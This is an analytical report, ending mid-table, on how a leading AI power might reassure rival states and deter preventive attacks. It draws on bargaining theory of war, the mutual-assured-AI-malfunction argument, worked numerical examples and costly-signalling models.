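# How a leading AI power could reassure its rivals, and whether they could believe it

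## Why an AI lead could provoke preventive action

In international security, reassurance means the steps one state takes to convince another that it will not attack or dominate it, provided the other holds back. Strategists have begun to ask what reassurance could do in the competition over artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that a state far enough ahead in AI might one day be able to dictate to all the others, and that states which see this coming may try to stop it while they still can.

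In this report, the *leader* is the state that is ahead in AI, together with the companies under its jurisdiction, and a *rival* is a state that fears what the leader could do with its lead. A *decisive advantage* is enough superiority for the leader to impose its will on every rival without unacceptable harm to itself, and to keep doing so. *Preventive action* is sabotage, cyberattack or military force that a state uses to stop a future gain in another's power. It differs from pre-emption, in which a state strikes first because it believes an attack on it is imminent, though writers on AI often say "pre-emptive" when they mean preventive. In the fifth chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Karl Mueller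 of RAND notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

The technology at issue is mostly hypothetical. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all of it.

For now the United States leads in AI, and China is the rival that matters most. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes how the two countries saw their positions in early 2026. American officials and AI executives assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay there. Most reports of official thinking in China agreed that experts there saw no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regarded the contest as gradual and thought that using AI across the economy mattered as much as having the best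 model. So at that point, analysts expected the fear that could lead to an attack more than they had observed it.

### The argument that rivals will act

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of the danger. It argues that a lead could grow quickly if a developer built an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the human pace, then ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The first state to get there could use the results to develop weapons. These could give it what the paper calls "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that wrecks another country's infrastructure while leaving its nuclear forces intact. They could even give it a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear nuclear retaliation, perhaps because it can find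 every submarine and mobile launcher or shoot down every missile.

A rival has reason to fear both that the leader will lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, and that it will keep control, which would endanger the rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the rival to act in either case, through increasingly severe steps. It first spies on the project, then uses insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage the AI's training so that the system turns out worse than its makers hoped. If that fails, the rival can launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. It can then bomb data centres, though the authors think this will probably be unnecessary, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

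They argue that defence is much harder than attack. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. A state that bids for monopoly should therefore expect a rival to disable its project before it is finished. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already holds between the AI powers. They see it as mostly good news, because a state that expects sabotage will not make the bid. But they want governments to maintain it by making clear which acts will bring which response, siting data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection.

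Katzke and Futerman (2024) are less optimistic about living under such threats. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind a US race for superintelligence are also reasons against it. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match a slow one or interfere in time. The leap must also defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise the loser could still threaten the winner's cities. But a rival that understands this has a strong reason to strike before the project is complete. Because the rival would also want to avoid a nuclear war, it would look for an attack small enough to contain, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Tighter security would not remove the danger, because rivals that could no longer keep pace by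 stealing the research would have more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not take preventive action, and find none of them convincing. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would lose its reason to race. The leader might hide its project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

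They model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. It does better to hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine.

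That threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman value winning alone at only 2. If it were worth 9, the state would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would not race. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, since racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. They chose a low value because they expect the winner of a race to face war, loss of control over its own system and the end of democratic checks at home. A government that thought it could escape those dangers would value winning more highly, and its rivals would have to guess how much more.

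### Doubts about a decisive advantage

The political scientist James Fearon, in the fourth chapter of the RAND volume, doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage over a state with nuclear weapons. He argues that these weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has a minuscule economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. AI would change this only if it enabled either a first strike that destroyed all of the target's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

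Fearon thinks a disarming strike and a perfect defence are both unlikely, for reasons that depend little on how capable the AI is. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons all at once, in thousands of steps that could each go wrong. Because nobody can rehearse such a strike, an attacker could not reliably estimate its chances of success, and the target could lower them with decoys and by moving its forces at random. Perfect defence looks even harder, because a state that feared it could deliver bombs without missiles, by smuggling small devices into the leader's territory or sending them towards its ports in underwater drones. Worry about American missile defence already appears to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

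If Fearon is right, the second of Katzke and Futerman's conditions fails, which removes the best reason to race and the best reason to attack a state that does. Subnuclear dominance would also matter less, because a nuclear state can answer any threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear use. The outcome then depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which has the better forces. But this should reassure only states that have nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to make armies more effective at taking territory from states that don't, and such a state could reasonably fear the leader even if China need not. He also allows that AI might weaken nuclear forces as states now deploy them, and that the scramble to restore them would itself be dangerous.

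Mazarr objects to the idea of a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between an advance in the laboratory and a factory or weapon that uses it. On such a path, there is no single moment when one side can impose its will, so the other side never has to act immediately to avoid defeat. His forecast conflicts directly with the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. Much of the dispute about preventive war depends on whose forecast of the pace is right.

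He also thinks that the threat of sabotage is weak. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence on the other's progress to justify a war, and no obvious threshold marks when to attack. If both sides adopted the doctrine anyway, each would watch the other with near paranoia, ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence. His point about targets applies mainly to bombing. The defenders of MAIM rely on less escalatory steps, such as corrupting a training run, which requires no missiles. Mueller raises a different problem with these, which is that attacks subtle enough to hide may also achieve less. One spoiled training run might delay a leader with several strong companies by some months.

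The broadest case for calm is a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two other researchers, which RAND has summarised. They examined six ways AI might lead to war. Among these, AI could make states fear a rival's coming strength, make aggression easier, cause upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, or give leaders bad or hawkish advice. The researchers find it unlikely that any of the six would directly trigger a major war, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further. These restraints offer less protection against a cyberattack on a data centre than against a large war. Mueller also warns that limited actions are harder to deter and that small wars can grow into big ones.

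### What leaders believe, and what states have done before

The dispute so far has been over what AI will actually do, but Mueller's most useful point is that decisions to attack depend on what leaders believe it will do. A government convinced that its rival is months away from a disarming first strike has a motive to act, even if Fearon is right that such a strike is unrealistic.

Public statements by AI companies can encourage such beliefs. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed. A planner in Beijing or Moscow could take that as a statement of intent. Mueller advises the leading power not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but he concedes that the American government has little influence over such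 claims compared with companies trying to attract investors. Mazarr hopes that progress will be visibly gradual enough to calm everyone. His own doubts about intelligence gathering make this less certain, because a government that cannot see well into its rival's laboratories will guess at what is happening there.

Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, believing it can put the technology to better use afterwards. In that case, it would want to steal American research and would gain little from wrecking it. A leader that wanted to keep its lead for good could also be the one that attacks. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

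The closest precedent is the treatment of nuclear programmes, which states have considered attacking and have sometimes attacked, both covertly and openly. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. But the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

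These cases can't be used to estimate the probability of preventive action over AI, because they are famous examples and leave out the programmes that rivals chose to tolerate. The would-be attackers were also stronger than their targets, none of which had nuclear weapons at the time. In a contest over AI, the state tempted to strike would be the one falling behind, and its target would be a nuclear power. This should make an open attack much less likely than it was against Iran, though it gives less reason to doubt that a rival would use a computer worm. Nuclear programmes also have facilities that an outsider can recognise, while military and civilian AI may be almost indistinguishable, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe stress in the sixth chapter of the RAND volume. A rival would therefore know less about what to hit and when, which could lead it either to hesitate or to attack more widely.

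Data centres are now military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Iran was not trying to slow anyone's progress in AI, so the attacks show how exposed data centres are but provide little evidence about whether a lead in AI would provoke an attack.

### Protect, threaten, reassure

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three kinds. The leader can protect its AI projects so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. It can threaten to respond so harshly that an attack looks too damaging for the rival. Or it can reassure and reward the rival so that leaving the leader alone looks tolerable.

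Protection includes active defences, concealment, hardened buildings and software, and enough spare capacity to survive the loss of some sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy of this kind, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without staking its safety on winning the race or slowing it. The great advantage of protection is that a rival does not have to believe anything about the leader's intentions. But it has immediate drawbacks, including slower progress. An attacker can also look for whatever the leader left unguarded, and may find even an unlikely attempt worthwhile if it takes almost no resources. In the more aggressive half of Mueller's "protect and preempt", the leader destroys the rival's means of attack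 beforehand, which risks starting the war it hoped to avoid.

Threatening retaliation requires less new spending from a state that already maintains large armed forces. Such threats work best against large attacks, which the victim can trace and would surely answer. They deter small or deniable attacks less well, since the attacker may doubt that the leader will retaliate or find out whom to blame. A threat to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, because that state might willingly accept damage to its own AI industry if the leader's more valuable industry suffers too.

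A government deciding whether to attack compares what it expects from attacking with what it expects from doing nothing. Protection and threats affect only the first expectation, while reassurance affects the second. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which entered a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel something similar. Making war more damaging may do little to deter a desperate government, because it is driven by what it expects to happen if it does nothing. The reassurances Mueller mentions include joint AI development by American and Chinese firms, openness that allays suspicion of imperial aims, and deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack. Mazarr would begin with a formal commitment by both powers not to pre-empt each other's progress.

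These measures can conflict. A leading power cannot harden its data centres as far as possible and also leave them exposed as a pledge of good conduct, and technology it shares to calm a rival may help that rival attack. Spare capacity and the ability to trace cyberattacks to their source are easier to combine with other measures because they threaten nobody.

Mueller does not expect reassurance to achieve much between Washington and Beijing in the near term, but thinks it more promising with other states. Reputations change slowly, and foreign governments will nearly always find some act or remark that confirms their suspicions. Rewards also have a credibility problem, because a state can cut off trade or abandon an agreement. He therefore favours benefits that continue only while both sides behave, and terms that leave little reason to break them. The leader's vulnerability can reassure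 a rival too, but only while the rival believes it could hurt the leader badly enough to deter misconduct. A decisive advantage would remove that ability, which is why, in the bargaining theory of preventive war, even a sincere promise lacks credibility.

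## Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

War harms everyone who fights it, so if two governments knew how a war between them was likely to end, both would do better to agree on something close to that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. He imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money, so a fight is worth $30 to each on average. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

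More generally, let *p* be the probability that state A wins a war against state B, and let *a* and *b* be A's and B's losses from the war, as fractions of the prize's value. Unless they like gambling, both states prefer any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists however unequal the two states' power is, though a very weak state may get little from the bargain. So even a huge lead in AI does not by itself explain why anyone would fight over it.

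### Private information and commitment

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still miss such a bargain. One is that each government has private information about its own forces and its willingness to fight, and an incentive to exaggerate some of it and hide some of it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about its opponent and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not settle the disagreement by talking, because Russia had no reason to believe it and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. A government with a powerful AI-designed cyberweapon would face the same difficulty, since demonstrating the weapon would show others which weaknesses to repair.

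The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This may happen even when the two agree about who is stronger and what each wants, because no world government exists to enforce their agreement and the prospect of future dealings does not always keep them to it. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again does not restrain them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. A leader with a decisive advantage would be similarly free from retaliation.

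The two problems call for different remedies. A leader that has no wish to exploit a decisive advantage only needs to prove it. Signalling models describe this situation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could commit itself not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, note that if convincing evidence of a leader's motives is enough to prevent a conflict, the problem was purely one of information. But if the leader would be tempted to exploit its advantage, its rivals could understand its motives perfectly and still have reason to attack. To reassure them, the leader would have to change what it will be able to do later, or what it would gain by doing it.

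Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that states could settle a dispute over a prize they cannot share by holding a lottery with the same odds as a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. A decisive advantage seems to be such a prize, since two rivals cannot both have it. Two evenly matched governments could therefore toss a coin for the right to build superintelligence first. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result, so this is a commitment problem too.

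### When power is about to shift

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state (here, the AI leader) and a declining one (its rival) bargain over a prize. In each period, the leader proposes a division, and the rival accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins the war keeps the whole prize from then on. Suppose both know that the leader's chance of winning will jump in the second period and stay there. From that point, the leader will offer the rival only what the rival could expect from fighting at its new, worse odds. The most the leader can do to make up for this is let the rival have the whole prize in the first period. If that and the later offers together are worth less to the rival than fighting at its first-period odds, the rival attacks.

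In this model, both sides understand each other correctly. The rival attacks because it expects to dislike the peace that will follow once the leader is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States did not think Iraq would ever invade American territory, but it did not want one state to gain so much bargaining power over the world's oil. Similarly, a country that is falling behind in AI has a motive to act, even if it does not fear conquest, if it expects that after some date the leader will settle every dispute over trade or territory on its own terms.

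Before the First World War, leaders in Berlin and Vienna feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise that it wouldn't. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because Austria would have had to give way to a stronger Russia, and Russia would have been tempted to press further whatever it had originally intended. This fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it caused the war on its own. Private information may also have contributed.

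Powell shows that the same mechanism lies behind a wide range of conflicts, including coups and civil wars. Under his general condition, war follows, even when both sides have complete information, if the rising side's position improves from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace would save. The rising side's position is measured by what it could secure by fighting. The surplus is the value of everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting now. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. The rising state can compensate the other for each of a series of small shifts, but compensation for a single large shift would have to continue long after the rising state had lost any reason to provide it.

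Complete information can even make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain made concessions to Germany while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and decided to fight in 1939 as it became convinced that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. A leading AI power that opens its laboratories to foreign inspectors should likewise not expect to reassure them if what they find is threatening.

### A worked example

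These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real countries. A prize is worth 1 in each period, and both states value each period at 0.9 times the one before, so holding the prize forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The winner of a war keeps the prize forever. The rival would win with probability 0.5 if it fought today, but only 0.05 from the next period on, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.5.

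For the rival, war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5, or 4.5. War in the next period would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.5, or 0, so the leader will then be able to take the whole prize because the rival would gain nothing by resisting. The most the rival can get from peace is therefore the whole prize today and nothing afterwards, a total of 1. Since this is less than 4.5, the rival fights now.

If war also costs the leader 0.5, the leader expects 4.5 from it too, and together they lose 1 of the 10 they could have shared. Under Powell's condition, the leader's position improves by 0.9 × 9 − 4.5, or 3.6, far more than the surplus of 1.

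If something guaranteed the rival a share *s* of the prize in every later period, peace would be worth 1 + 9*s* to it, so a share of about 0.39 would be enough to prevent the war. The leader would keep about 5.5 for itself, more than the 4.5 it expects from fighting, so it should willingly agree. But without the guarantee, the leader can take back that share in the next period at no risk. Both sides know this today, and the leader would be tempted to do so even if it honestly wanted to keep the peace.

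A smaller shift also prevents the war. If the rival's chance of winning fell only from 0.5 to 0.45, its later position would be worth 4, and peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6, slightly more than war. The rival would tolerate a fall to about 0.44 in a single period, but not a larger one. Yet it would accept the whole decline to 0.05 over nine equal steps in return for 90 per cent of the prize in the first period, 85 per cent in the second, and so on down to 50 per cent in the ninth. After that the rival would get nothing, so slowing the shift keeps the peace without protecting the rival's final position.

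Finally, suppose that war would reduce the rival's payoff by 4 instead of 0.5. War now would be worth only 1, the same as peace, so the rival would have no reason to attack. If war reduced its payoff by more than 4, it would prefer peace. In either case, keeping the peace would still mean losing everything from the next period on.

Reassurance can therefore prevent war by guaranteeing the rival a share or by slowing the shift in power, while nuclear weapons prevent it by making an attack too dangerous. A rival that holds back only because of that danger does not trust the leader and may keep looking for a safer way to attack. If AI cannot neutralise the rival's nuclear weapons, as Fearon argues in his RAND chapter, they also limit how far its bargaining position can fall.

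### Strong states and their assurances

*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024) describes how the balance of power affects whether other states believe a state's threats and assurances. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States worried that its threats were not credible, because war with the Soviet Union would have been disastrous for both. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it had the opposite difficulty with Iraq. Saddam Hussein could easily believe that the United States would attack him, but not that it would leave him alone if he cooperated with weapons inspectors. A leading AI power would have similar difficulty reassuring a state that it could defeat with little loss to itself.

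Even so, Debs doubts that empty assurances are a good explanation of war. He models a strong state that bargains with a weaker one twice and cannot commit to offering the same terms the second time. The weaker state doesn't have to fight over this, because it can demand more at the start to make up for what it expects to lose later. In his model, war happens instead because the strong state hopes to crush its opponent in one battle so it never has to concede anything again.

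This does not overturn Powell's result, because the weaker state in Debs's model fears revealing its weakness rather than losing power. There is also a limit to what a rival can demand in advance. In the worked example, the rival already receives the whole prize in the first period but would need four and a half times that amount.

Debs's rereading of Powell's condition is more encouraging for a state that is already strong. He notes that, for a shift in power of a given size, war is more likely when the rising state starts out weaker, because attacking it then looks more attractive. If the rival in the example had a 15 per cent chance of winning today instead of 50 per cent, war would be worth only 1 to it and it would gain nothing by fighting. The United States is already strong, but whether this protects it depends on what counts as winning, since a state that could never defeat the American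 armed forces might still be able to wreck a data centre.

### Bargaining over power itself

The shift in power has so far been taken as given, but a rising state that expects an attack has a reason to limit its own growth. Fearon points out that it can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, if it can transfer them reliably. European powers once did something similar when, after one of them had expanded, they let its neighbours take territory as compensation. Thomas Chadefaux took the idea further in *Bargaining over Power* (2011), concluding that shifts in power never lead to war when both sides have complete information and can negotiate over what makes them powerful. If they do fight, something must have made such negotiations impossible or not worthwhile.

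In AI, the sources of power include advanced chips, the data centres that house them, and trained models. A leader could share some of these or agree to have fewer of them. In the example, the rival's chance of winning would then fall less. This is more reliable than a promise about future conduct, because the rival would not depend on the leader's goodwill for what it already held. But a shared model loses its value once the leader has trained a much better one, so the leader might have to keep sharing.

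Such concessions can themselves create a commitment problem. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to extract more later, and Fearon suggests this may have contributed to a war that neither side wanted.

States can sometimes bargain safely over things that make them stronger. In a model that Fearon published in 1996, which Powell explains in detail, two states bargain over territory, and each piece that one of them gains improves its chances in a war. If those chances change smoothly, the states never fight. The stronger state demands a little more in each round, taking as much as the other will give up without fighting. They may fight, however, if some piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, makes the chances jump. The state that gave up the pass would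 immediately face much larger demands, so it prefers to fight while it still holds it.

How big the jump must be depends on the model. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can be enough if the states are patient, because the losses from war are then trivial compared with the value of a very long future. Powell changes the model so that war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the prize. In some cases the jump then has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). For instance, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, one side's probability of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points.

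Mazarr expects a thousand small steps, while Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a sudden acceleration, and the difference affects the risk of war. If each new data centre or model makes the leader only slightly stronger, a rival can tolerate even a very large eventual lead. But if one project would automate AI research and let the leader pull away, a rival might go to war to stop it. An agreement that covered only such a project might prevent that war, even if it left the rest of the competition alone.

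### Not knowing whether the shift will come

The basic model assumes that both sides see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make, and that the risk of war depends heavily on whether other states can observe them. If they can, peace prevails, because the state knows that investing would provoke a preventive war and decides against it. This is close to the peace that Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to maintain by threatening sabotage. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete it in secret and present the others with the result. Knowing this, the others may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

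Openness is therefore worth more in this model than in Powell's. It lets other states deter a government from choosing to shift the balance of power, but it does not stop a shift that comes from economic growth nobody chose. AI has features of both kinds of shift. A government can decide whether to fund a secret military project, but it may find it much harder to halt progress that comes from companies competing for customers.

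Uncertainty may also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than in standard models. Patell and Guest apply similar reasoning to AI. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would abuse one. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint only has to last until then. Each doubt the rival already has reduces what the leader must do to keep it from attacking.

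The worked example shows how much doubt about the shift may be needed to prevent war. Suppose the rival thinks that its chance of winning will fall to 0.05 with probability *r*, and otherwise will stay at 0.5 for good. If war reduces the rival's payoff by 0.5, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (1 − *r*) × 4.5, and the rival attacks as soon as *r* is above about 14 per cent. It may therefore go to war even though it thinks the shift will probably never come. If war reduces its payoff by 3, it waits unless *r* is above about 44 per cent, so uncertainty protects against war much better when war is already very damaging.

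### Applying the theory to AI

Delaney's blog post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence. Satellites can show roughly how much computing capacity a country has, but they can't show which algorithms it runs or how capable its systems are. This uncertainty will grow if developers keep their best models for internal use for longer. A rival with good spies in the leading project could still form a decent picture.

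Delaney considers commitment the more serious problem. A country that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and military cooperation, but nobody could impose those penalties on a country with a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. On this view, rivals could accept the leader's superintelligence if they had a guarantee that the leader would share the resulting wealth and leave them independent, and they would find this much more attractive than risking nuclear war. Without a guarantee, their sovereignty would depend on the leader's goodwill.

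Delaney's proposed remedies follow from this diagnosis. More transparency would probably help, though it could also alarm a rival that had underestimated the leading power. Better lie detection might show whether the leaders who sign a treaty intend to keep it. An AI system that refused to help its own country disempower others would be more useful against the commitment problem, because it would restrict what the leading power could do after gaining the advantage.

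Two readers replied that the post exaggerates the danger. One put the probability that superintelligence would give its sole owner a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, mainly because nuclear retaliation is hard to prevent. The other expected AI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that develop gradually and out of sight. Neither they nor Delaney derive their figures from a model, but the gap between them matters because it could determine whether a rival attacks. In the worked example where war would do little damage, a rival would wait if it put the probability of the shift at 10 per cent but attack if it put it at 50 per cent.

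AI also fits the theory badly, partly because companies do most of the development. Bargaining models usually treat each state as a single actor that decides how to use its own power. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, makes the same simplification in a model where two governments decide how fast to develop AGI and exactly one gets it. But in the United States, a company could produce a shift in power that the government neither planned nor promised to prevent.

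Patell and Guest reply that this matters less than it seems. The government can buy what the companies develop, and in 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Rivals may also assume the ties are closer than they are. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. So an American government promise that did not cover the companies would reassure few people in Beijing.

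A government's interests can also differ from its country's. Powell describes a faction that goes to war because victory would help it stay in power, even though the country would be better off with a settlement. A rival government that expected to lose office for accepting second place in AI might likewise attack even if the leading power's offer was good enough for the country.

Powell also identifies a cause of war that doesn't require a sudden shift in power. A state may be able to deter its enemy but be unable to afford it indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States to war or dictatorship. If AI forced a rival to keep buying new decoys, submarines and defences for its nuclear forces, the rival could face a similar choice, even on the gradual path that Mazarr expects. The leader could make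 that less likely, and also worry the rival less, by holding back from weapons that threaten those forces.

The model is least accurate in treating war as a single gamble whose winner keeps the prize for good. A state that bombed or hacked the leader's data centres would probably gain only time, since the leader could rebuild. In the example, if victory gave the rival the prize for just three periods before the leader recovered, war would be worth about 0.86 to the rival, and it would do better to accept 1 today and remain at peace. This considerably weakens the case for open war, but not for covert sabotage, in which the rival gives up far less and which it can repeat. A rival that would never start a war over AI might still corrupt a training run every few months. To prevent that, the leader would have to offer more than the model suggests.

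## What a costly signal can and cannot show

A rival learns little when a leading power says it has no wish to dominate anyone, because an aggressive power would say the same. To convince the rival, a restrained power has to do something that an aggressive one would not do. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other in this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

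Suppose a government can pull its tanks back from a border, at a risk it values at 10. If it wants lasting cooperation and values that at 15, it will accept the risk. If it plans to invade later, the trust it could win is worth perhaps 5 to it, because invading would be harder without the tanks, so it will leave them in place. The neighbour can therefore treat a withdrawal as evidence that the government wants cooperation. This works only if the risk is greater than 5, so that a government planning to invade won't accept it, and less than 15, so that one seeking cooperation will.

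Offensive realists in international relations think states have to assume the worst about each other, whatever gestures they make. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

Kydd applies his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who tried to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Even if Washington had trusted him completely, Gorbachev could not have used that trust to dominate the United States, because it had thousands of nuclear weapons. A leading AI power with a decisive advantage might be able to dominate rivals that trusted it, and this changes whether a trustworthy or an untrustworthy leader would give up more to be trusted.

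### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. A government ties its hands when it creates a cost that it will bear only if it breaks its word. This is often an audience cost, a penalty that voters or other governments impose on a leader who breaks a commitment. A president who publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty ties their hands in this way. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover, whatever it does next. Fearon's example is mobilising troops, though this is rarely a pure case, because mobilised troops also make a war easier to win.

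Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notices that these differ in when the government pays and in whether its later conduct affects how much it pays. Two more kinds are therefore possible. One is installment costs, which come due in the future whatever the government does. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory to show that it will defend the ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year, is an installment cost. But a government can sometimes stop paying for upkeep, so a promise of future installments may need something else to make it credible.

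A government incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them through its later conduct. Bomb shelters, for example, are expensive to build, but they make war less harmful, so a government that goes to war recovers some of the expense. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy moved the families of American personnel out of the Guantanamo base. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals were preparing for casualties, and Nikita Khrushchev received the report just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. Neither step would have helped the United States much in battle, but both reduced the harm it would suffer if it carried out a threat of war.

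All these reducible costs signal a willingness to fight. Quek mentions an inverse form, which would raise the cost of carrying out a threat, but leaves it aside because he is interested in how threats become credible. Reassurance needs this inverse form. In Patell and Guest's version, the leader gives up something valuable at the start and gets it back only if it refrains from exploiting its advantage. It might, for instance, place assets in escrow with a third party.

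### A model of the leader's signal

Patell and Guest compare the four kinds of signal in a simple game. Chance decides whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. The leader knows its type, but the rival knows only how likely each type is. The leader chooses a signal of size *m*, and the rival sees it and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game and lowers each side's payoff by *c*. If the rival waits, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival.

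Domination is worth *V* to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A dominated rival loses *V_B*, which is more than *c*, so a rival certain of being dominated would rather fight now. If the leader refrains, both sides get zero, apart from anything the leader gave up to send the signal.

These are the payoffs for an aggressive leader. For a restrained leader, *V* is zero.

| Kind of signal | The rival attacks | The leader dominates | The leader refrains |
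|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −*c* | *V* − *m* | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment cost | −*c* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Reducible cost | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | 0 |

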